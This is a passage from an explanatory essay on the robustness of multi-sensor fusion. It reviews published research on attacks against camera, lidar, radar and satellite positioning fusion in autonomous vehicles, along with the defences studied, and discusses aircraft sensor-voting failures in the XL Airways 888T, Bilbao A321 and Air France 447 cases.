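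The small losses under radar disturbance are not evidence of robustness, because a sensor with too little influence to do much harm also has too little to correct another sensor's errors. Suppose a system calculates its score for a pedestrian as 0.95 times the camera's score plus 0.05 times the radar's. A false radar score can change the result by at most 0.05. But if an attack lowers the camera's score to 0.1, a perfect radar score of 1 raises the result only to 0.145. In all the camera tests, performance fell sharply even though the radar data were undisturbed.

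The study attributes the imbalance to the design of the systems. Camera images are dense, while the radar returns only scattered points. Detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter discards false radar points, which explains why adding them did little harm. It also discards the radar points from a real pedestrian whom the camera has missed, so the radar cannot correct the camera's error.

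The comparison between the sensors is rough because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blurred image with that of a 70% loss of radar points. An attacker who knew the models might also find a more damaging radar disturbance than the general ones in the study.

### How satellite positioning can take over

Which sensor dominates can also change while a vehicle is moving. Xiao and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion cannot completely protect against attacks on sensors, and they cite the navigation system mentioned earlier, in which satellite positioning became dominant. This can happen because of the standard way of combining position estimates.

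A Kalman filter, the usual method, gives more weight to estimates with less uncertainty. If the satellite reading has variance g² and the vehicle's estimate from its other sensors has variance s², the satellite reading gets the weight

w = s² / (s² + g²)

Suppose the satellite reading has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the other estimate has one of 0.1 metres. The satellite reading then gets a weight of about 1%. Many systems also reject a reading that differs too much from the current estimate, for example by more than three times their combined standard deviation, which is about 3 metres here. A false reading just inside that limit moves the fused position by only 3 centimetres.

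On a road with few landmarks, the standard deviation of the other estimate might grow to 2 metres. The satellite reading's weight then rises to 80%, and the rejection limit widens to 6.7 metres. A false reading just inside the new limit moves the fused position by 5.4 metres, enough to put the car in another lane.

The error can persist after the other sensors recover. After accepting the false reading, the filter calculates a standard deviation of only 0.9 metres for its new position. If the lidar then finds a landmark and gives the correct position to within 0.1 metres, that reading is 5.4 metres from the fused position. This exceeds the rejection limit, which has shrunk to 2.7 metres, so the filter discards the correct reading as faulty.

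These numbers illustrate only the mechanism, because real filters process many readings and increase their uncertainty between readings. The weights are optimal when errors are independent, random and of known size. They are not guaranteed to be optimal when an attacker chooses the error and its timing, because the formula uses only a reading's estimated uncertainty and doesn't account for whether someone has falsified it.

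### False points that agree with the image

Comparing sensors should catch a false reading if each one measures the same quantity. But a single camera image gives an object's direction without directly measuring its distance. Extending a detected car's outline away from the camera produces a frustum, a region shaped like a pyramid with its top cut off, and the car could be anywhere along it. Many systems rely on lidar to determine where in the frustum the car is.

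In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated false lidar points that matched nothing in the camera image. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion algorithms. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

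The results changed when the false points lay in the same direction as a real car, because the image is then consistent with the points whatever their distance. The system may detect a car that isn't there or place the real one at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the model.

In the large simulation, at least one arrangement of false points produced a false detection for nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away. This held for all seven algorithms, including the four that used fusion. For all but one algorithm, about half of the real cars at 35 metres could also be hidden by at least one arrangement. These figures count a car if any version of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Hallyburton and colleagues also placed false points at controlled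 distances behind a car in a physical experiment, but they had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the attacker and the target moving.

The camera and the lidar are redundant for direction but not for distance. This is like the car described earlier, which had one satellite receiver and two wheel-speed sensors. An attacker who falsifies the only measurement of a quantity doesn't have to outweigh any other sensor.

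### Is fusion still better than one sensor?

Some evidence favours fusion. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built four versions of the same object detector, one using only camera images, one using only lidar data and two fusing both. On unaltered Waymo data, the fusion models had mAP scores of 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera model and 0.238 for the lidar model. The fusion models usually did better than the camera model when an attacker altered the camera images, and much better than the lidar model when the lidar data was altered.

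This comparison leaves out a lidar-only model, which scores 0.238 however badly an attacker alters the camera images. If an image attack pushes a fusion model below that score, the system would have done better without the camera. Wang and colleagues found that every model they compared did very badly under the strongest attacks on the whole image. Adding a sensor can therefore make a system more robust to attacks on its existing sensor while exposing it to attacks on the new one.

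Researchers also disagree about which sensor is the weak point. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, considered an attacker who has tampered with one sensor and can change its data but has no access to the rest of the car. They concluded that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, while attacks on the lidar could be severe. In one tracking system, random errors of 100 pixels in the camera's detections made little difference, but errors of half a metre in the lidar's detections greatly reduced performance. In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, false lidar data made the car brake for a nonexistent object in one test and hit a stopped car in another.

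These results are compatible once the differences between the systems and attackers are taken into account:

| Study | What the system fuses | Attacker's knowledge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Mostly camera and lidar features | Full knowledge of the model | Camera attacks hid objects |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion* | Camera and radar features | None of the model | Camera disturbances did far more harm |
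| Wang and colleagues | Raw data or features from camera and lidar | Full knowledge in the main tests | Fusion usually beat the attacked sensor alone |
| Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) | Features or detections from camera and lidar | Rough position of a car | Lidar attacks worked if they matched the image |
| Hallyburton and colleagues (2023) | Finished camera and lidar detections | Only the data of one sensor | Lidar attacks did far more harm |

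Architecture probably explains much of the difference between Cheng's results and Hallyburton's later ones. In the tracking systems, the camera supplied only flat boxes around objects, and the lidar supplied their positions. A false box can't change much if the lidar determines where everything is. In Cheng's models, altered camera features entered the calculation before the network had detected anything.

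Which sensor dominates depends on the task as well as the design. Wang's detectors only had to draw boxes on an image, which a camera or a lidar can each do to some extent alone. The two sensors were therefore more redundant than they would be in a system that has to estimate distances, which lidar does much better than a camera. In the camera-radar systems, the camera dominated because the radar data were so sparse.

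The damage an attack can do also depends on what the attacker knows about the system. Cheng's attacker searched for the image change that would most damage a particular model, whereas adding random errors to camera detections only tests whether a tracker tolerates a poor camera. Such limited tests may therefore make a camera look harmless when an informed attacker could exploit it. But full knowledge of the system is a lot to assume, and lidar attacks that need only the position of a nearby car may be the more practical threat to some systems.

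### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, often made Wang and colleagues' fusion models perform worse when the training attacks targeted one sensor. Training on attacks that altered the whole camera image reduced the mAP of a model that combined the raw data from 0.361 to 0.200 on unaltered data. The model also became less robust to camera attacks, except the strongest, under which every version did badly.

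Training on camera attacks made the models more vulnerable to lidar attacks, and training on lidar attacks usually made them more vulnerable to camera attacks, though to a lesser degree. A likely reason is that a network learns to rely less on the sensor attacked in training and more on the other, although Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The general loss of accuracy must also account for part of the decline in robustness.

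The side effects were smaller when the training attacks altered only the areas around cars, which is closer to what an attacker could do on a road. After training on lidar attacks restricted in this way, the same fusion model had an mAP of 0.338 on unaltered data, compared with 0.301 after training on attacks that altered all the lidar points.

Training on attacks against both sensors together avoided many of these problems but improved robustness only slightly. The model that fused raw data withstood attacks on a whole image or lidar scan somewhat better. The model that fused features still did worse under camera attacks than it had without the training. When an attack altered only the lidar points around cars, every trained fusion model did worse than the untrained ones.

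Cleaning up the images before the model processes them doesn't seem to be enough either. Cheng and colleagues tried five simple defences, such as compressing or blurring the image. Their attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time unless the defence was strong enough to interfere noticeably with normal detection.

### Keeping the sensors separate

Another approach is to preserve each sensor's evidence until the end. Hallyburton and colleagues (2023) started from the running score that a tracker keeps for each object to decide whether it is real. The score rises when a new measurement fits the object's expected path and falls when a sensor that should have detected the object does not. If a sensor normally detects such an object with probability P, a miss changes the score by log(1 − P).

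Conventional fusion adds both sensors' contributions into one score, so it has the same weakness as the face and fingerprint lock. Suppose false lidar data form a smoothly moving object that raises the score by 3 in each frame. The camera does not detect it, and because the camera normally detects 90% of such objects, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. The total still rises by 0.7 per frame, so after enough frames the tracker accepts the object as real.

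Hallyburton and colleagues proposed an asymmetry monitor, which also keeps a separate score for each sensor and marks the object as invalid if the scores differ by more than a set amount. After ten frames in this example, the combined score is only 7 because the lidar's score of 30 and the camera's score of −23 largely cancel out. The 53-point difference between them shows that the sensors disagree.

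The monitor is less effective against frustum attacks, because the camera detects a car in the right direction and both scores can rise. The second design therefore uses the camera image to estimate each object's distance, from clues such as its apparent size. It tracks objects separately with each sensor, then compares their positions in space. In this form of late fusion, the camera provides an independent but less accurate measurement of distance.

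Hallyburton and colleagues tested both designs on 36 scenes from one driving dataset, KITTI, and 135 from another, nuScenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which each attack made the car detect danger that did not exist, with KITTI first:

| Attack on the lidar | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
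| Earlier data replayed | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
| Earlier data replayed in reverse | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Real object moved along the frustum | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

Ordinary fusion greatly reduced the effect of a simple false object but gave little protection against the frustum attack. The monitor helped in every case, and separate tracking helped much more. The worst result for separate tracking was 14%, so the paper's introduction overstates the benefit when it claims a reduction in safety-critical incidents to under 5% for all attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues say they had not tuned the ordinary fusion system, so the improvement may be smaller over a well-tuned one.

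The new defences were not tested against attacks redesigned to defeat them, and many image-classifier defences failed that kind of test. Separate tracking relies on the camera's estimate of distance, so an attacker who could falsify that too might make both tracks agree. This would require misleading two sensors consistently, which is harder than misleading one.

A more immediate problem is that the safety figures count only cases in which the car detects an object that isn't there. They leave out cases in which an attack hides a real object and the car wrongly treats the road as clear. When only one sensor detects an object, both defences treat the object as false and discard it.

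That assumption did harm in the attack that erased real objects from the lidar data. In the KITTI scenes, the attack caused the lidar-only system to lose track of an additional 0.49 objects per frame on average. With ordinary fusion, the increase was only 0.06, because the camera still detected most of the erased objects. It was 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with separate tracking. The defences that had removed most of the false objects also kept the camera from making up for most of the objects missing from the lidar data.

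## How can several sensors be made wrong together?

Tracking objects separately with each sensor stopped most attacks on the lidar because the camera still supplied a correct position for comparison. A joint attack removes that comparison by making several components wrong at the same time. One misleading object can affect every sensor on a car because they all observe the same physical objects. An attacker might also create false signals that agree with one another, or interfere with something all the sensors need, such as a common clock.

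### One object that every sensor misses

Changing an object's shape can fool a camera and a lidar together because, unlike a sticker, a new shape changes both the pixels in the image and the points in the lidar scan. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a computer search, with full knowledge of the detectors, to find small changes to the surfaces of ordinary objects that would make both a camera detector and a lidar detector miss the objects. This challenged the assumption, generally held by designers of fusion systems, that at least one sensor would stay correct during an attack.

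Researchers digitally added altered versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car to 100 recorded road scenes. The detectors, from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, had found the unaltered objects in every scene. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object. It succeeded every time with the cone and the bench, and 91% to 97% of the time with the toy car. No rule for combining the detectors' final outputs could have recovered the missed objects, because neither output contained them.

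Random dents of about the same average depth hid the cone from both detectors only 8% of the time. So a cone damaged by accident would rarely cause this failure, but someone who searched for the right shape could cause it in every scene.

In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none. Those runs used one cone on one road at 30 km/h and differed only slightly, so they are closer to one scenario repeated 100 times than to 100 independent tests.

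The physical tests were smaller. A lidar on a real car, paired with an older Apollo detector, found a normal cube in 84 of 99 frames and an altered one in 1 of 108. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors on a miniature road, where the detectors found the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and both missed the altered one at 18 of 20.

They suggested adding radar as a possible defence but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) studied systems with all three sensors in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. In recorded scenes with simulated radar, they first tested an object that other researchers had designed to fool camera and lidar. The camera found the target car in 1% of the scenes and the lidar in 51%, but the radar found it in all of them, so the attack failed once radar was added.

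It did not defeat an attack designed for three. Zhu and colleagues placed small panels near a car or on it. The panels changed the camera image, added or blocked lidar points, and deflected part of the radar signal so that less of it returned to the sensor. A real test car then drove towards the target at two locations, recording 343 frames without the panels and 351 with them:

| Detector | Frames in which it found the car, no attack | Frames in which it found the car, under attack |
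|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one of the three | 100% | 10% |

No detector found the target from more than 15 metres away. Between 5 and 10 metres, at least one found it in 24% of frames. Even these late detections may not help, because driving software usually ignores an object until it has been detected several times in quick succession. When Zhu and colleagues passed the results to Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision at both locations. Without the attack, the car stopped 8 metres short of the target.

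Cao and colleagues had tested only late-fusion systems, which combine finished detections. Zhu and colleagues also attacked six systems that fuse the sensors earlier. They used recorded scenes and designed the panels separately for each one. The share of target cars that the systems detected fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. They also estimated how much each sensor influenced the result. In each of the six systems, one sensor accounted for 69% to 99% of the influence. In a seventh system, which used late fusion, the three sensors had roughly equal shares. Equal influence makes it harder to defeat a system through one sensor, but it doesn't protect the system when all three are wrong.

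Existing defences helped only partly. Smoothing the inputs lowered the success rate of the cone attack from 100% to 66%, and retraining the detectors lowered that of Zhu and colleagues' attack from 94% to 50%. Neither team reports redesigning its attack to get past the defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### False signals that agree

Sensors can also agree on an object that isn't there. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) studies this possibility in systems that merge camera and lidar data early. These systems match lidar points to pixels using their calibration, the measured positions and angles of their sensors. If false lidar points fall on exactly the pixels that show a false pedestrian, the merged data appear to describe one real person.

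Khan and Hasan inserted matching images and lidar points of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes. The detector accepted 342 of these fake objects as real (85.5%), including 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians. They made all the insertions digitally, without building attack equipment or deceiving a real sensor. They acknowledge that their simulation leaves out sensor noise, changing light and the difficulty of synchronising two false signals.

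It is also doubtful that the experiment tested fusion, because its detector, PointPillars, uses only lidar data in its standard form. Zhu and colleagues used it as the lidar part of their system, and a review by Khan, Islam and Hasan lists it among the detectors that work without a camera. Khan and Hasan describe a version that first attaches image features to the lidar points, but report no results for false points without a matching image.

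That comparison matters because the false points were copied from real cars and pedestrians in the same dataset, so a lidar detector should recognise most of them whatever the camera shows. If the points alone had fooled the system 85% of the time, the false image would have contributed nothing. The 342 detections would only be evidence that agreement between sensors deceives fusion if matching false data had succeeded more often than false points alone, or than a false image and false points placed in different parts of the scene.

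### When one sensor's data arrive late

A camera and a lidar take measurements at different moments, so the fusion software pairs images and scans whose timestamps are close enough. It normally does not check whether the contents match. If a timestamp is wrong, the software may combine a current image with an old scan, even though both sensors measured correctly.

Suppose a car 4.5 metres long crosses a junction at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The camera image is current, but the lidar scan is 0.1 seconds old. The car has moved 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres since the scan, so the two sensors show it in positions 2 metres apart. Boxes around the two positions overlap by 2.5 metres out of a combined length of 6.5 metres, or 38%. If the scan is 0.3 seconds old, the gap is 6 metres and the boxes do not touch, so the software may report two cars.

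A delayed scan can misplace parked cars too. If a vehicle approaches a parked car at 20 metres per second and does not correct for the delay, a scan that is 0.1 seconds old places the parked car 2 metres too far away.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of such delays in an attack they call DejaVu. They left the images and scans unaltered and delayed them by one to five frames. The table gives the mAP for cars after a delay of one frame:

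| System | No delay | Camera late | Lidar late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 0.841 | Almost unchanged | 0.097 | About the same as lidar alone |
| BEVFusion | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.305 | 0.096 |

A one-frame delay was about 0.1 seconds for MVXNet. It may have been longer for BEVFusion, because the labelled frames in its dataset are half a second apart. MVXNet's score for pedestrians, who move more slowly, fell less, from 0.876 to 0.342.

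A system that scores near zero may still have detected cars, because the test counts a box as wrong if it is too far from the car's true position. The standard KITTI test for cars requires an overlap of 70%, so the 2-metre error in the example would fail even if the detector had found the car and drawn a box of the right size. Shahriar and colleagues found that some boxes were shifted towards the objects' earlier positions and some objects were missed altogether. A car may respond to a misplaced box, unlike a missing one, although an error of 2 metres can still be dangerous.

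BEVFusion scored lower when both sensors were late than when only the lidar was late. The late image and scan came from the same moment, so they agreed with each other, but both showed where the cars had been earlier.

Tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, depended more on the camera. A camera delay of three frames cut the tracking score by 73%. When both sensors were late by the same five frames, the score fell by only 1.4%, compared with 60.5% when the delays varied at random. The steady delay kept the frames in order, so the tracker could still follow each car. But five frames are about half a second, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time. That error could matter greatly for the timing of braking, even though it barely lowered the tracking score.

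To show that an attacker could produce such mismatches, Shahriar and colleagues built a small version of a vehicle network that replayed recorded sensor data. They disturbed the clock that its computers shared, which made the software pair images and scans from different moments. They also sent old lidar data to Autoware in a simulator. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

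To delay sensor data, an attacker would need access to the network inside the vehicle, which is much harder to get than a place beside the road. But overloaded computers and ordinary network faults can also delay data, so timing errors could be a shared cause of accidental failures too.

Combining sensors also depends on calibration. If the assumed angle between the camera and the lidar is wrong by 1 degree, a lidar point 20 metres away shifts by about 35 centimetres, and one 40 metres away by about 70 centimetres. At 40 metres, a pedestrian's lidar points could fall on the background in the camera image. Both sensors may be working perfectly, and adding another lidar would not help if the software aligned it using the same wrong angle. Khan and Hasan explain that early fusion relies heavily on calibration, but did not measure how much a calibration error reduces accuracy.

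### How far do these results apply to cars on the road?

The experiments differ greatly in how much of the attack was physical:

| Study | Physical part | Digital or simulated part |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Lidar at full size, and both sensors in miniature | Main success rates and collisions |
| Zhu and colleagues | All three sensors on a moving test car | Planning and collisions |
| Khan and Hasan | None | The whole attack |
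| Shahriar and colleagues | Clock disturbance on a small test network | Accuracy losses and collisions |

Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because their sensors recorded real panels from a moving car. However, they assumed an attacker who knew the whole system and could choose where to attack, and the test car went no faster than 20 miles per hour. None of the four studies tested an attack on a commercial driverless car. Baidu has run taxis with Apollo, but they may use different models, sensors and safety checks from the open-source version.

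Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and stressed that fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle. The error also has to survive fusion, tracking and planning, and often has to last for many frames. For example, a false lidar object usually has to seem very close to make a car brake, and creating one within 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors.

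Later stages can also make an error worse. A false object at medium range may not cause braking by itself, but if it appears to move towards the car's path, the prediction software may forecast a collision and make the car brake hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues identify this as more feasible than making a false object appear very close to the car. A test of the detector alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

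The 2026 review by Khan, Islam and Hasan lists limited real-world testing and a focus on short-term effects among the field's main gaps. So there is good evidence that an attacker can make several sensors fail together in research systems, but no basis for estimating how often an attack on a commercial car would succeed.

### What consistency checks miss

Consistency checks between sensors, such as the asymmetry monitor, look for disagreements. In 90% of Zhu and colleagues' frames, the detectors agreed that there was no car ahead, so a check of this kind would have found nothing.

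Late data can pass more elaborate checks as well. Shahriar and colleagues discuss three published defences, although they argue from how these work and did not test them:

- PercepGuard checks whether an object moves as its type should. A car in a replayed recording still moves like a car.
- Connecting the Dots checks whether the objects in a scene normally occur together. Old data show a scene that really existed.
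- PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors. A short delay may not create a conflict large enough to notice.

Comparing the scene with the vehicle's own motion adds information from outside the camera and lidar, but this check too can miss a steady delay. Suppose a vehicle approaches a parked car at a constant 20 metres per second. In both current and late scans, the parked car gets 2 metres closer every 0.1 seconds, which matches the wheel speed. The scans and the wheel speed differ only when the vehicle changes speed. If it brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, scans that are 0.1 seconds late imply a speed 0.7 metres per second too high. This is an error of 7 centimetres per frame, which ordinary measurement error might hide.

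Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that compares camera and lidar features over three consecutive messages. When delays were constant, it rated a randomly chosen attacked sequence as more suspicious than a normal one 97% of the time on one dataset and 99% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. When delays were random, the figures fell to 92% and 88%, because some sequences still looked normal. They also recommend protecting the timing data with signed timestamps and more than one time source, which would make the sensors less dependent on a single clock.

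Checking whether the data is physically plausible may be more useful against objects that aren't there. A solid object blocks a lidar's laser and leaves a gap in the points behind it. Khan and Hasan added false points without removing the real ones behind them, so software that looked for this gap might have rejected many of their false cars. Each of their scenes was also a single moment. On a road, a false pedestrian would have to stay in the right place in both sensors' data from frame to frame while the vehicle moved.

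Hidden objects need a different check. The altered cone still reflected laser pulses, but the trained detectors did not recognise the pattern as an object. A simpler program that reported anything solid above the road surface, without trying to identify it, might have found the cone. But it would probably also react to harmless things such as steam or a plastic bag, and an attacker who knew about it could look for a shape that defeated it too.

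### Evidence from ships

Ships can compare sources that differ more than a camera and a lidar do. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, combined a camera, radar and AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and size. They collected data with an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England, and tested attacks and defences at sea and in controlled experiments.

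The system checks whether a ship appears in all the sources that should detect it, whether the positions match, and whether its size is plausible. The size check can catch an attacker who has made the sources agree. For example, a false AIS signal might report an oil tanker at the position of a buoy. The radar would detect the buoy, so the first two checks could pass, but the echo would be far too small for a tanker.

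Walter and colleagues measured loss, the gap between the system's confidence and the truth. Compared with single-source systems, theirs reduced loss by up to 100% for false signals and for patches that mislead the detector, and by up to 35% for attacks that combined several alterations. These figures are best cases, and a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed. If a system is 80% confident in a ship that doesn't exist, a 35% reduction in loss still leaves it 52% confident.

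The study supports combining diverse sources, but the way the system combines its checks could weaken them. Each check that a ship passes adds a fixed amount to the system's confidence in it, and each one it fails subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose the false tanker starts with a confidence of 0.6 and each check is worth 0.1. It passes the first two and fails the size check, so its confidence becomes 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is higher than before the checks even though one of them exposed it. Walter and colleagues let developers give some failures a larger penalty, but in this example the penalty for failing the size check would have to exceed 0.2 to bring the confidence below its starting value.

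## What happens when components disagree or fall silent?

Every fusion rule allows some kind of error, including the ship system's method of adding up checks. A case with only two detectors shows why.

Suppose two independent detectors each miss 5% of objects and raise a false alarm on 2% of empty scenes. If the system accepts an alarm from either one, it misses an object only when both do, which happens for 0.05² = 0.25% of objects. But either detector can now cause a false alarm, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If the system instead requires both alarms, it misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of objects and raises false alarms on only 0.02² = 0.04% of empty scenes.

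The table applies these rates to 10,000 scenes, of which 100 contain an object. It also includes a majority vote among three such detectors.

| Rule | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5 | 198 |
| Either of two | 0.25 | 392 |
| Both of two | 9.75 | 4 |
| Two of three | 0.7 | 12 |

The third detector reduces both kinds of error, as long as the failures are independent and nobody interferes. If an attacker can trigger or blind one detector in a two-detector system, the damage depends on the rule for combining alarms. Under the either-alarm rule, triggering one detector causes a false alarm every time, while blinding one raises the miss rate only from 0.25% to 5%. If the system requires both alarms, blinding one detector hides every object, while triggering one raises the false alarm rate only from 0.04% to 2%.

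If an attacker blinds one detector in a two-of-three vote, both of the others must raise the alarm, and the miss rate becomes 9.75%. If the attacker triggers one instead, either of the others can complete the vote, and the false alarm rate becomes 3.96%. An attacker who controls two detectors can suppress or trigger the system's alarm at will.

If a system needs alarms from k of its n detectors, an attacker has to trigger k of them to be sure of faking an object, and blind n − k + 1 to be sure of hiding one. Raising k makes objects harder to fake but easier to hide. Adding detectors can make both harder, but only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. The asymmetry monitor and separate tracking, the defences against false lidar objects described earlier, in effect required both alarms.

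### Two frozen sensors and a correct one

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and Flight 888T was meant to check its systems. BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, published the official report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). Two of its senior investigators, David and Sartorius, also described the case in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

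An A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The flight computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose.

Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. According to the official findings reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal readings for cruising flight. They had stopped at nearly the same time and angle, and the monitoring system did not warn the crew.

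Later in the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft to check the stall protection. The Airbus manual specified about 14,000 feet for this check, but they did it at about 3,000. They waited for the protection to activate, but it could not activate while the two frozen sensors still indicated a cruising angle. At 99 knots, sensor 3, which was still working, triggered a stall warning.

The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed. The flight computers then switched to a mode without automatic trim, and nobody adjusted the stabiliser by hand. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the captain lost control. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning.

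BFU (2015), a report by the German air accident investigation authority, explains how this kind of vote works on an Airbus A321, a longer aircraft in the same family. The computers compare each sensor's angle with the mean of all three and reject any sensor whose reading differs from the mean by more than a set amount. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, later calculations use only those two.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4 degrees while sensor 3 correctly reads 16. The mean is 8, so the stuck sensors differ from it by 4 degrees and the correct one by 8. When two of three readings agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean, so computers that reject the reading farthest from the mean will reject the third one first. If the computers on Flight 888T used this method, sensor 3 could not have activated the protection. The median would have failed too, because it is guaranteed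 to work only when fewer than half of the sensors are faulty.

The stall warning still worked because it did not require a second sensor to agree. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains that on the larger A330, after the computers lose the normal protections, the warning responds to the highest valid angle. A single sensor can therefore trigger the warning, rightly or wrongly.

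The aircraft on Flight 888T also estimated its weight in two ways, once from the angle of attack and once from its take-off weight and the fuel it had used. The estimates differed enough to trigger a message asking the crew to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison revealed a problem because the second estimate did not depend on the frozen angle-of-attack sensors, but a message about weight was a poor way to warn pilots that their stall protection might not work.

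The sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for test flights, improvised the check and began it far too low. A safe test would have allowed for the possibility that the protection didn't work.

### The same fault with the opposite effect

In the 2014 incident that BFU investigated, an A321 carrying 109 people was climbing out of Bilbao when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. The protection activates at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster, and that angle fell to 4.2 degrees during the climb. The computers therefore lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to one. It was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. During the descent, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, because it disagreed with the others.

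The pilots stopped the descent after about a minute but had to keep pulling back on the stick for almost an hour. They switched off the unit that processed sensor 3's data, which changed nothing because the computers were already ignoring it. Technicians on the ground looked at the readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the computers had only one unit they still accepted, so they turned the protection off. The aircraft then flew normally and landed safely.

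In 2008, two frozen sensors prevented a necessary protection from activating, and in 2014, two frozen sensors triggered an unnecessary one. Changing the angle at which the protection starts would not solve both problems, because a higher angle would make false activations rarer but real stalls more likely.

After the 2014 incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, which forces the computers to stop relying on the vote. The European regulator made the procedure mandatory. The US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring new flight computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, including when several are blocked at once. Such detection could use evidence other than whether the sensors agree. For example, an angle that stays exactly constant while the aircraft changes speed is suspicious even if two sensors report it.

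### When all the airspeed probes iced up

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's computers detected that they had lost reliable data.

An A330 calculates its airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with three devices called Pitot probes. Each probe has its own heating controller and supplies a separate computer. This separation protects against a broken computer or controller, but all three probes fly through the same air. According to the BEA, ice crystals probably blocked them. The investigation found no malfunction in the heating controllers, but at high altitude, crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them.

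The flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the other two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both and switch to a mode with fewer protections. They also switch to this mode if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

The check for a sudden fall can catch an error that the vote misses when two readings are wrong. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 270 knots and ice reduces two of its three airspeed readings to 150 and 140, so the median is 150. If the computers reject the correct reading as an outlier, the average of the other two is 145. A sudden fall from 270 to 150 would still trigger the switch, because the computers also compare the speed with its recent value. If the two wrong readings fell together slowly enough,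 neither the vote nor this check would catch them.

On Flight 447, inconsistent speed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect and removed the protection against stalling. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation says the aircraft's systems responded as designed. But the two copilots did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. One raised the nose sharply, and the aircraft entered a stall that they did not recognise. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings became unreliable. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two, so flying steadily until the readings returned might have prevented the crash.

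The Australian investigation authority, ATSB, describes a similar failure that ended safely. Blocked drain holes in the Pitot probes caused false speed readings in all three systems at various times during take-off and climb. The aircraft detected the problem and disconnected the autopilot, and the crew landed safely. A crew can therefore survive the loss of all three speeds, but the pilots are then the last safeguard and have to take over without warning while some of their instruments are wrong.

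### An image detector that mishandled missing scores

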